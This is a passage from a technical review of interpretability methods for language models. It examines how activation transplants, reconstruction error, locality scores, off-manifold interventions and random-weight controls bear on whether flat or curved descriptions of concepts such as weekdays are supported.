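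An autoencoder usually isn't invertible, so decoding the base's own coordinates gives something other than x_base. The difference is the reconstruction error, e_base = x_base − D(E(x_base)), and the researcher has to add it back:

x_new = D(z_new) + e_base = x_base + D(z_new) − D(z_base).

For PCA, the error is the part of the activation outside the subspace, and this case also reduces to the first formula. Flat methods therefore keep the error automatically. A comparison would be unfair to the curved autoencoder if it discarded the autoencoder's error.

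When the decoder is curved, adding the error back can distort the new activation. Suppose a Monday activation lies at (1.2, 0), slightly outside a ring of radius 1, and the encoder records only the angle. The error is (0.2, 0), which points outwards. Thursday's angle decodes to (−0.90, 0.43), where the same error points mostly inwards. Adding it gives (−0.70, 0.43), which is 0.82 from the centre and 6 degrees away from Thursday's angle. One remedy is to record the error relative to the curve, as "0.2 outwards", so that it turns with the angle. The new activation is then (−1.08, 0.52), at the original distance of 1.2 from the centre. This in effect makes the interface an invertible map near the ring, because the angle and the outward offset together determine the activation.

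### What happens to the reconstruction error

A simple check is to run the procedure without swapping any coordinates, which ought to leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

| Treatment of the error | New activation | Result if no coordinates are swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | D(z_new) | the base's reconstruction |
| Kept from the base | D(z_new) + e_base | the base's activation |
| Taken from the donor | D(z_new) + e_donor | a mixture of base and donor |

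Dropping the reconstruction error can do serious damage. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, selected 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, then replaced the activation at the city's token with its reconstruction, without transplanting anything. At layer 1, on one of their two sets of prompts, the model kept 95, 67, 56 or 1 per cent of its knowledge, depending on which of four public autoencoders they used. The size of the error is a poor guide to the damage, since the autoencoders that kept 67 and 1 per cent had similar average squared errors (2,245 and 2,130). The 1 per cent figure is puzzling, because transplants through the same autoencoder changed the country correctly 86 per cent of the time.

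Keeping the base's error avoids this damage, but the error may still contain information about the base's city that counteracts the swap. The swap could then fail because the chosen coordinates don't encode the country, or only because the error outweighs their effect.

Another problem is that the error would change if the network had reached the new state naturally. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring features, such as 16 out of 32,768. A small change in the activation can replace one of the top 16 features with another. The reconstruction then jumps although the activation barely moves, so the error must jump in the opposite direction. In five public pairs of autoencoders, the features that switched on or off produced a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change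 in the activation.

Li then tested what happens when the error stays fixed. The study switched off single features in Pythia-70M and used two methods to predict the coefficients one layer later. On ordinary text, the first method had a median relative error of 0.12 and the second 0.74. But when Li wrote the predicted coefficients into the model together with the unchanged error, the first method was worse at predicting how the choice between singular and plural verb forms would change. Its predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the second method and 0.237 for predicting no change. More accurate coefficients can therefore give less accurate predictions of behaviour when the error stays fixed.

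Nobody can compute the right reconstruction error for a transplant, because no real run has the base's values for some coordinates and the donor's for others. Using the donor's error would let information reach the network without passing through the chosen coordinates, so a successful transplant would be weak evidence about those coordinates. Keeping the base's error is the best default, but it makes a poor autoencoder look precise. In the extreme case, a decoder that always returns the same point would leave the base unchanged. It is worth reporting results both with the error kept and with it dropped, alongside the run without a swap.

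### Why changing the target isn't enough

In the weekday example, copying the donor's whole activation would also produce "Saturday", even if the coordinates under test were unrelated to weekdays. A convincing transplant has to change the target and leave everything else alone, and locality measures whether everything else is unchanged.

The standard test comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a researcher takes the coordinates that supposedly hold the country from the activations for Tokyo (the donor) and transplants them into those for Paris (the base). The model should now answer "Japan" when asked for the country of Paris, but still complete "People in Paris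 speak" with "French".

For an attribute A, Huang and colleagues define two scores:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about A for which the model gives the donor's value.
- **Isolation** is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the model keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. To check that a method generalises, one version of the test uses new cities and another uses new prompt wordings. The donor prompt can be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city without asking about any attribute.

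In Llama2-7B, replacing the whole activation scored only about 40 out of 100. Leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50, because isolation would be nearly perfect and cause would be close to zero. An average near 50 is therefore not evidence of success, and we need to look at the two scores separately. For the language of new cities, a sparse autoencoder averaged 48, but it scored 92 on isolation and only 5 on cause, so the transplant almost never worked.

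The score for doing nothing can also be higher than 50. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask to choose which individual neurons to swap at layer 1 of GPT-2 small:

| Attribute to change | Neurons swapped | Country correct | Continent correct | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 89% | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Continent | 12% | 97% | 48% | 72% |

The mask seems to have swapped almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, swapping everything or nothing would give roughly the scores in the table. A learned subspace got both attributes right more than 90 per cent of the time, so the model stores them in a way that a better method can separate.

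Low isolation can also reflect the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. With their best method, isolation for a city's country also rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. A comparison of a flat and a curved interface should therefore use the same attributes, layer and pairs, and show both scores at several interface sizes.

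Locality tests also constrain the flexible maps that can fit any hypothesis. In the proof by Sutter and colleagues, the inverse map only has to find an activation that leads to one right answer. If several questions could follow the word "Paris", the same activation has to produce "Japan" for the country, "French" for the language and "Europe" for the continent. This is harder, though a flexible map could still do it if such an activation exists. The constraint applies only when the question comes after the city. Some RAVEL prompts begin with an example such as "city to country: Toronto is in Canada", so the activation at the next city's token can already contain the question, and a flexible map could give a different activation for each question.

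### Questions chosen after the state has formed

Ma and colleagues closed this loophole in a July 2026 study. They saved the activation h at the end of a prompt and only then chose an operation k, such as a comparison or an update. The network's response is a probability distribution over outputs, σₖ(h). A state's signature is the collection of these distributions over many operations. Two states count as equivalent if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions, averaged over operations, is small.

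This separates states that happen to give the same answer now. Two programs may both hold the value 5 in a register but give different values after the next instruction. The data include such pairs and differently worded prompts that describe the same state. The prompts concern relations between objects, small programs and logical proofs. For each kind, the researchers used 16 operations to train interfaces and held back four for testing. The detailed results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B.

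Four architectures compete to compress the states:

- **Shared** uses one code for every operation.
- **Local** has a separate encoder and decoder for each operation.
- **Mixture** combines shared and local parts through a gate that depends on the operation.
- **Distributed** spreads the information over several components, with no central code.

A prequential code, with added penalties for rank and gates, measures how compact each description is. The researchers then transplant codes from donor to base and compute three scores. Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the intended change. Locality is the share of other items that keep the base's value. The third score is one minus the share of transplants that needlessly copy names, numbers or other content from the donor. The last row of the table shows the scores when nothing is transplanted.

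| Architecture | Description length, Qwen / Llama (nats) | Target correctness | Locality | Avoiding donor copying | Reported composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 1.292 / 1.187 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Local | 1.508 / 1.481 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mixture | 1.672 / 1.594 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Distributed | 1.981 / 1.863 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
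| No intervention | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The composite is the average of the three scores, so doing nothing scores higher than Mixture and Distributed and almost as high as Local. The separate scores are more informative, and the shared code does well on all three. The reported composite for Distributed is lower than rounding in its three component scores can explain. The supplement gives error rates of about 4 per cent for other items and 3 per cent for donor copying, where the table implies 12 and 15.

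The researchers also varied the donor. A same-family donor comes from the same kind of task as the base, and a cross-family donor from a different kind. A matched-random donor gives an intervention of the same size at the same place, without the matching role. For these, the study's main results give only composites:

| Architecture | Matched-random donor | Cross-family donor | Same-family donor |
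| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Local | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mixture | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Distributed | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The shared code's cross-family score of 0.78 is only slightly below 0.88, but a target correctness of 0.34 would be enough to reach it with perfect locality and no donor copying. This may be close to what happened, since Ma and colleagues report that cross-family transplants often preserve the base's context and fail to produce the target. Random donors do worse than no intervention, which shows that a badly chosen code disrupts the output. In a separate test, blocking the paths that carry the shared code removed 75 per cent of the target effect, while blocking matched control paths removed 15 per cent.

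### How strong is the case for a shared code?

The shared code has the shorter description length on both models, but the size of its advantage depends on the penalties. The study adds 0.02 nats per dimension of rank and 0.05 per gate. At the stated rank of 64, the rank penalty would be 1.28 nats, which is more than the shared code's total description length on Llama. The penalties must therefore enter the totals at some other scale, or the active rank must be lower. If the gate penalty does enter directly, Distributed's 16 gates add 0.80 nats, which is more than the difference between its description length and the shared code's.

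The architectures also preserve the signatures about equally well, with average divergences between 0.33 and 0.35, so Ma and colleagues describe the advantage as one of economy, not accuracy. But the largest possible divergence is 0.69 in nats, or 1 in bits, so all four codes lose much of the original states' effect.

The researchers tested the method for bias towards shared codes by applying it to 16 small transformers built with known architectures, four of each type. It identified 14 correctly but mislabelled two Local networks, one as Shared and the other as Mixture. One false "Shared" label among the 12 networks that were not Shared is a rate of 8.3 per cent, above the study's limit of 5 per cent. Twelve networks are too few to test that limit, because even a method with a true rate of 20 per cent would produce no false "Shared" labels about 7 per cent of the time. The method's failure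 to identify two of the four Local networks is more worrying, because Local is the closest alternative to Shared in both language models.

These tests don't compare linear with nonlinear descriptions. The shared code is itself linear, with 64 dimensions, and the codes it was compared with differ in how they divide the work between operations. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the result would hold against every nonlinear encoder. They note that a curved set of states might need many linear dimensions but few nonlinear coordinates, and that a nonlinear code with a much shorter description and equal fidelity would change their conclusion. That description length would have to include the code's parameters, and the code would have to pass the same transplantation and locality tests. The study's most useful contribution to that comparison is its design, which requires the encoder to produce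 a code before anyone chooses the question.

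## How can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

A transplant can change the target, leave everything else unchanged and still be poor evidence about how the network normally works. The swap may affect the output through a pathway that the network never uses in ordinary runs, or put the network into a state that no input produces. The encoder and decoder may also perform computation that, under the hypothesis, happens in the network.

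### Inactive pathways

Suppose part of an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the variable of interest, but does not affect later layers. The second is 0 for every input, but later layers would respond if it changed. The variable affects the output through a third entry, r, and the output is r + 2h₂. The base has r = 1 and (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0), so its output is 1. The donor has r = −1 and (h₁, h₂) = (−1, 0), so its output is −1.

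Now we transplant the coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This coordinate is 0.71 in the base and −0.71 in the donor, so the swap moves the base by 1.41 in the negative diagonal direction, to (0, −1).

| What the transplant copies | New (h₁, h₂) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ alone | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| both entries | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| the diagonal coordinate | (0, −1) | −1 |

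The diagonal swap produces the donor's output because it reads the variable from h₁ and writes it into h₂. Neither entry affects the output in ordinary runs, and copying both from the donor doesn't change the output.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this mechanism with a similar toy network and then found it in GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, and the variable was the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had traced this variable through attention heads that communicate via the residual stream, and had found that the layer-8 MLP contributed little. This MLP is a small network that expands the activation from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768. The last projection discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so the expanded activation can contain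 many directions like h₁.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each transplant reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the other name.

| What the transplant copies | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
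| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the ineffective part is what the projection discards. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that three important attention heads can't read. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, and the MLP direction fails both.

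The researchers had tested on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in the training data, so holding these out does not expose the problem. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply

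In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the entry that everyone agrees carries the signal, r in the example above. Once they removed the ineffective part, the transplant kept only 20 per cent of its effect, so the test seems to reject a correct direction.

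This result depends on a scaling choice. The vector that remains after removal is shorter than length one, and the 20 per cent comes from using it at that length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, restores the whole effect. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives a smaller one. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the diagonal direction also passes it. The toy network is too small to evaluate the test, since it has a single output, only one direction affects that output, and every candidate reduces to that direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs and doesn't have this problem.

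Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that the preference score can be high even when the model's probabilities barely change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three such shifts would change it.

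Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is easier to criticise because they fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, so finding one does not test an interesting hypothesis about how the model recalls facts.

The two groups still disagree about what a successful MLP transplant means. An MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the variable but cancel each other's effects, and a transplant that changes only one of them would reveal a real representation. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely to hold for every MLP along the path. Their random-weight result supports them, since training can't have put a representation into random weights. Both groups found a strong effect in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend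 running such searches.

A curved interface can succeed for the same wrong reason, because its encoder can read the variable from a part of the activation that doesn't affect the model's output and its decoder can write it to a part that does. A comparable check would be to remove the part that has no effect from all activations, refit the encoder, and repeat the transplant.

### States the network never produces

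The diagonal swap left the activation at (0, −1), a state no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues studied such states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They proved that swapping coordinates between points in a set always gives another point in the set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. The only convex sets with this property are boxes aligned with the axes. In a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre.

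Grant and colleagues examined how common this divergence is in practice by testing three methods on models from the Llama family: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of alignment search. They measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

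A shift v is harmless to a later computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x. The simplest case is a shift that the next weight matrix sends to zero. Later layers may also respond only to a coordinate's sign. Suppose the coordinate is naturally 1 or 3, depending on another variable. A transplant may then put a 1 where only a 3 would occur, without changing the output. A shift that leaves the final answer unchanged can still change activations in the layers in between, so whether it is harmless depends on whether the claim is about those layers.

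For a harmful case, they built a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three hidden units is above zero. With ReLU replacing negative numbers by zero, the units compute

- ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5),
- ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

Class A has activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as intended. But the whole score comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on all four natural activations.

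Projecting the altered activation back onto the line between the two A activations removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused it. The projected point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and it also scores zero, so the network doesn't classify even the average of class A as "A". Staying on a straight line between natural activations therefore doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

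An intervention's harm can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value to the network. With natural activations, the network answers "C" only when the context value exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. After the intervention, any value above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected "A" every time.

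### Why both kinds of description are affected

Linear interfaces leave the manifold when the natural activations are curved. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre of the weekday ring, where there are few natural activations. A curved interface that records the angle and the distance from the centre avoids this problem because the ring fills a box in those coordinates, so every combination of values in the box is natural.

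But a flexible decoder is reliable only near the data used to fit it, and transplants create new combinations of coordinates that may lie far from that data. Training on the outcomes favors any activation that produces the right answer, even one the network never produces on its own. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is an extreme example. A curved interface can therefore produce activations that are closer to the natural ones than a flat interface does, or much further from them. Researchers should measure this distance for both interfaces against the same set of natural activations.

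### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose adds a penalty to alignment search. For each transplant, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of values. If x_new is the altered activation and x_target is this average, the penalty is

½‖x_new − x_target‖² − ½ cos(x_new, x_target),

where cos is the cosine similarity. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

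They also tested a version that applies the penalty only within the subspaces for the variables they hypothesised. The data were artificial activations from ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. Training on the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. In a harder test, they fitted the alignment on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, then did the reverse. The penalty improved accuracy on the new classes. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in that accuracy.

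This is encouraging, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from small artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to identify the harmful cases. The penalty's target is an average of activations, which can also be a problem on a curved manifold. If those activations differ in a variable that the hypothesis leaves out, and that variable lies on a ring, their average falls inside the ring. The penalty would then pull interventions away from natural states.

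They also outline a direct test for harm. The researcher fits a small flat patch to the nearest natural activations and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies outside it. If that part is harmless, adding it to many other natural activations should leave the outputs unchanged. The test can still miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

### When the map does the work: untrained networks

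A flexible map may produce the right answers even if the network contributes little, as the near-perfect alignments with untrained language models showed. One control is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses did not correct for the number of tests, so they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

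To run the test, the researcher fits the same kind of map to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048, provided none of them matches the trained network. The paper used 100 in each of three experiments with linear probes:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
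- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Coordinates of places, in Pythia-160M.** This comparison kept the trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

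False positives can therefore occur even when the map is restricted to be linear. Random layers pass on much of the information in their input, and a linear probe can still decode it. The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy isn't good evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so.

The choice of what to randomise also affects what the comparison tests. For the weekday ring, randomising everything except the trained token vectors would test whether later layers build or improve the ring, while randomising everything would test whether the ring depends on training at all.

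Reconstruction has the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights of the same mean and variance. A language model explained 100 features per autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the metrics respond to structure, but much of that structure comes from the text.

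One measure, the variety of tokens a feature responds to, did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most features in the randomised networks remained tied to one or a few. A similar check for a curved description would be to test whether the same curve appears for different wordings of a value, such as "Monday" and "the day after Sunday".

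*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the autoencoder instead of the network. Autoencoders with a frozen random encoder or decoder scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than fully trained ones when probes could use five features. A version that allowed small adjustments to a random decoder sometimes preserved the model's predictions better than a fully trained autoencoder. Comparisons between flat and curved descriptions would benefit from a similar baseline, such as a random subspace or an autoencoder in which only the last layer is trained.

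### Shuffled labels and withheld values

Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network unchanged but removes the hypothesised pattern from the labels. If the researcher shuffles every example separately, a map can succeed only by memorising examples. A harder test gives each value a consistent wrong label, as control tasks do for probes. In the weekday task, the researcher could train the map so that copying Thursday into "Two days from Monday is" produces "Tuesday" instead of "Saturday". A flat subspace that carries the starting day should still produce "Saturday", because the network adds the two days itself. A flexible map may learn to decode the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces "Tuesday".

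Withholding data tests whether the map has learned something general. For weekdays, there are at least three things to withhold:

- **Values.** Fit the interface without Wednesday, decode the curve's point for Wednesday, and check that the network treats the day as Wednesday.
- **Templates.** Fit on "Two days from Monday is" and test on "If today is Monday, in two days it will be". This can expose maps that rely on the wording.
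- **Combinations.** Include every day and every number of days in the fitting data, but leave out some pairs, such as Monday with three days. A map that has memorised an answer for each pair should fail on the missing ones.

An intervention can succeed on held-out data and still have the other problems. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new templates, and Sutter and colleagues fitted a wrong algorithm that worked on new inputs. The controls are most useful together, and each can be evidence against either a subspace or a manifold description.

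| Control | Evidence against a nonlinear description | Evidence against a linear description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove ineffective directions | The transplant fails after the encoder is refitted without them | The effect mostly disappears, or copying the whole component has no effect |
| Measure distance from natural activations | Correct answers come mainly from decoded states far from natural ones | Straight swaps work only when they leave the natural set |
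| Use untrained networks | The same map, refitted, scores about as well | The same subspace method or linear probe scores about as well |
| Shuffle labels | The map also learns to produce the shuffled answers | The subspace has enough dimensions to fit the shuffled labels |
| Withhold values or combinations | The curve misses the new value, or decoding it gives the wrong answer | The fitted directions don't transfer the new value |

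A failed control usually makes the score uninformative, but the description may still be true. If a nonlinear map succeeds on untrained networks, the researcher can reduce its size until it fails on them, then refit the smaller map to the trained network. If the smaller map succeeds there, that would be much better evidence for the description, especially if the map also works on withheld values and its decoded activations stay close to natural ones.

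## Which description does better in direct comparisons?

Only a few studies have compared flat and curved descriptions on the same test, and their results are mixed. Much of the advantage they report for either description comes from something other than shape, such as an offset, extra labels or a larger edit.

### A nonlinear entry in the shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, the public competition with fixed donors for each base, had a track for locating variables in activations. Its organisers, Arad and colleagues, scored each entry by its interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers. One team entered the track, with two variants of distributed alignment search.

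The first variant adds a small neural network that mixes the coordinates and then applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The second uses only the tanh. The table shows percentage scores on Llama-3.1-8B. "Carry" is whether adding two numbers involves carrying a one, and "answer position" is where the right answer appears in a multiple-choice list.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Answer position |
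| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Linear alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 |
| With tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – |
| With network and tanh | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 |

On the first three columns, which are attributes of cities from RAVEL, both variants beat the linear method by 8 to 12 points, but adding the network didn't improve on the tanh alone. On the carry variable, the tanh didn't help either. On answer position, the network did slightly better than the linear method, and on Qwen-2.5 it scored 81 while the other two methods each scored 78. These gaps are hard to interpret because the multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so each question is worth two points at any one layer.

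Arad and colleagues cite the theorem by Sutter and colleagues and ask for more controls to make sure that such methods find variables in the model rather than learn them on their own. The request is sensible, but the theorem may not apply to these entries. The organisers say the added network acts only during training. If so, the map used in the final test is linear, and the network affected only which subspace the training found.

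The tanh doesn't make the interface curved either, even if it stays in place during the test, because it is invertible and acts on each coordinate separately. If R is the rotation, the encoder computes tanh(Rx). Copying one coordinate of tanh(Rx) from the donor and then inverting the tanh gives the same result as copying that coordinate of Rx, which is what ordinary alignment search would do with the same R. The result could differ only if the decoder did not invert the tanh exactly.

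The competition therefore gives good evidence that standard training for alignment search can be improved, but little evidence that city attributes lie on curved surfaces. All entries were evaluated on the same models, pairs and hidden test data. Arad and colleagues credit "low-dimensional and non-linear projections" for the gains, so the size of the subspace may also have changed. To separate these explanations, one could train ordinary alignment search with the same number of coordinates and the same tuning effort, and fit all three methods to an untrained network.

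### Generating text about weekdays

Appapogu and colleagues compared a spline with flat subspaces in the benchmark that the first section used to show the importance of an offset. They draw a point s from a description of the weekdays and blend it into the activation h of a model that is answering an unrelated question:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The blend weakens as the answer continues. For each description, the evaluation uses five test questions and 30 sampled points per question. The total score is the harmonic mean of the scores for relevance, fluency, adherence to the prompt and variety, with a maximum of 2. Variety means how evenly the answers cover the seven days.

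| Description of the weekdays | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best description through the origin | 1.33 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for weekdays in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Appapogu and colleagues fitted the affine methods with some of the days withheld, so the fairer comparison is with a spline that was also fitted with days missing. That spline ties with the best affine method on Gemma and loses on Qwen and Llama. The spline fitted to all seven days wins on Gemma, ties on Qwen and loses to all five affine methods on Llama, so its one clear win depends on having more data.

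The first row shows that comparing a curve with a weak flat description can be misleading. The full spline leads flat descriptions through the origin by 0.60, 0.31 and 1.00, which would look like strong evidence for a curve. When it is compared with affine subspaces, the differences are 0.09, −0.10 and 0.01. Besides lacking an offset, the flat descriptions in the first row differ from the affine ones in their directions and often in their number of dimensions, but Appapogu and colleagues attribute most of the affine advantage to the offset.

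Tuning was not quite equal, because the affine scores are for the best of three subspace sizes, chosen using the same scores that the table reports. But the Llama scores vary by only 0.01 to 0.02 between data splits, so this choice can't explain a gap of 0.10. The sampling methods also differed. Points on the spline were spread evenly over the seven days, which should help its variety score, while points in the subspaces came from a bell-shaped distribution around the average. The width of that distribution was set by the typical length of the model's activations, not by the size of the weekday ring.

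The benchmark also counts an answer as a success if it mentions any weekday naturally. It doesn't test whether a point between Tuesday and Wednesday on the spline produces an answer about one of those days, although the curve's coordinate is meant to determine the day. A flat cloud of points in roughly the right place can therefore score well.

As a control, Appapogu and colleagues fitted the same flat methods to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "bread" and "window". They expected low scores that would improve with more dimensions, and found this on Gemma-3-1B and Llama. On Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. So a high score doesn't always mean that a method has found the structure of a concept.

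### Paths between two days

A test by Wurgaft and colleagues focuses on order, which the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues ignores. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the straight and spline paths described earlier for weekdays, months, letters and ages. At each of 50 points along each path, they replaced the last-token activation in 16 prompts with that point and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

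To judge whether the outputs were natural, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero if they are identical. The "energy" of a path is the sum, over its 50 points, of the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output curve.

| Task | Energy, spline | Energy, straight line | Ratio |
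| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

To judge the size of these numbers, suppose each average output puts all its probability on one day. An even split between Tuesday and Wednesday lies on or near the output curve, so it adds almost no energy. An even split between Tuesday and Friday is 0.35 from the nearest point on the curve. The whole straight path for weekdays therefore has about the same energy as two or three Tuesday-Friday splits, spread over 50 points. The model seems to give a fairly normal answer for most of the path. It then jumps from one day to a distant one, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation.

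The spline's paths are clearly more orderly, but three features of the design favour it.

- **The edits differ in size.** The spline method replaces 64 principal components and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation alone. The straight-line method replaces the entire activation, so it also deletes whatever else the prompt had stored there.
- **The paths use different amounts of labelled data.** The straight line from Tuesday to Friday uses the averages for those two days. The spline also passes exactly through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday.
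- **The measure rewards calendar order.** Both the spline and the output curve visit the days in the same order, so a path through Wednesday and Thursday should get a low energy whatever the shape between the averages.

A better flat alternative would join neighbouring averages with straight segments inside the same 64 components. On an ideal ring, the midpoint of a segment between neighbouring days is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, compared with 0.22 for the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday, so the segments would avoid most of the empty middle. If they did as well as the spline, the benefit would come from knowing the order of the days and not from the curve. This is a realistic possibility, because Todd and colleagues found in the line-break experiment described earlier that a straight-line target gave most of the benefit of a helix.

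Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line and without using the spline through the activations. They then measured how much of the variation along the spline path the result matched:

| Task | R² of the path found from outputs | R² of the straight line |
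| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is stronger evidence against the long straight line, because the search was free to find another route and ended up closer to the curve. The search also used only half of the 64 components. But the required outputs still passed through the intermediate days in order, and an obvious way to produce "Wednesday" is to move close to the average activation for Wednesday, so straight segments between neighbouring days might fit these paths well too.

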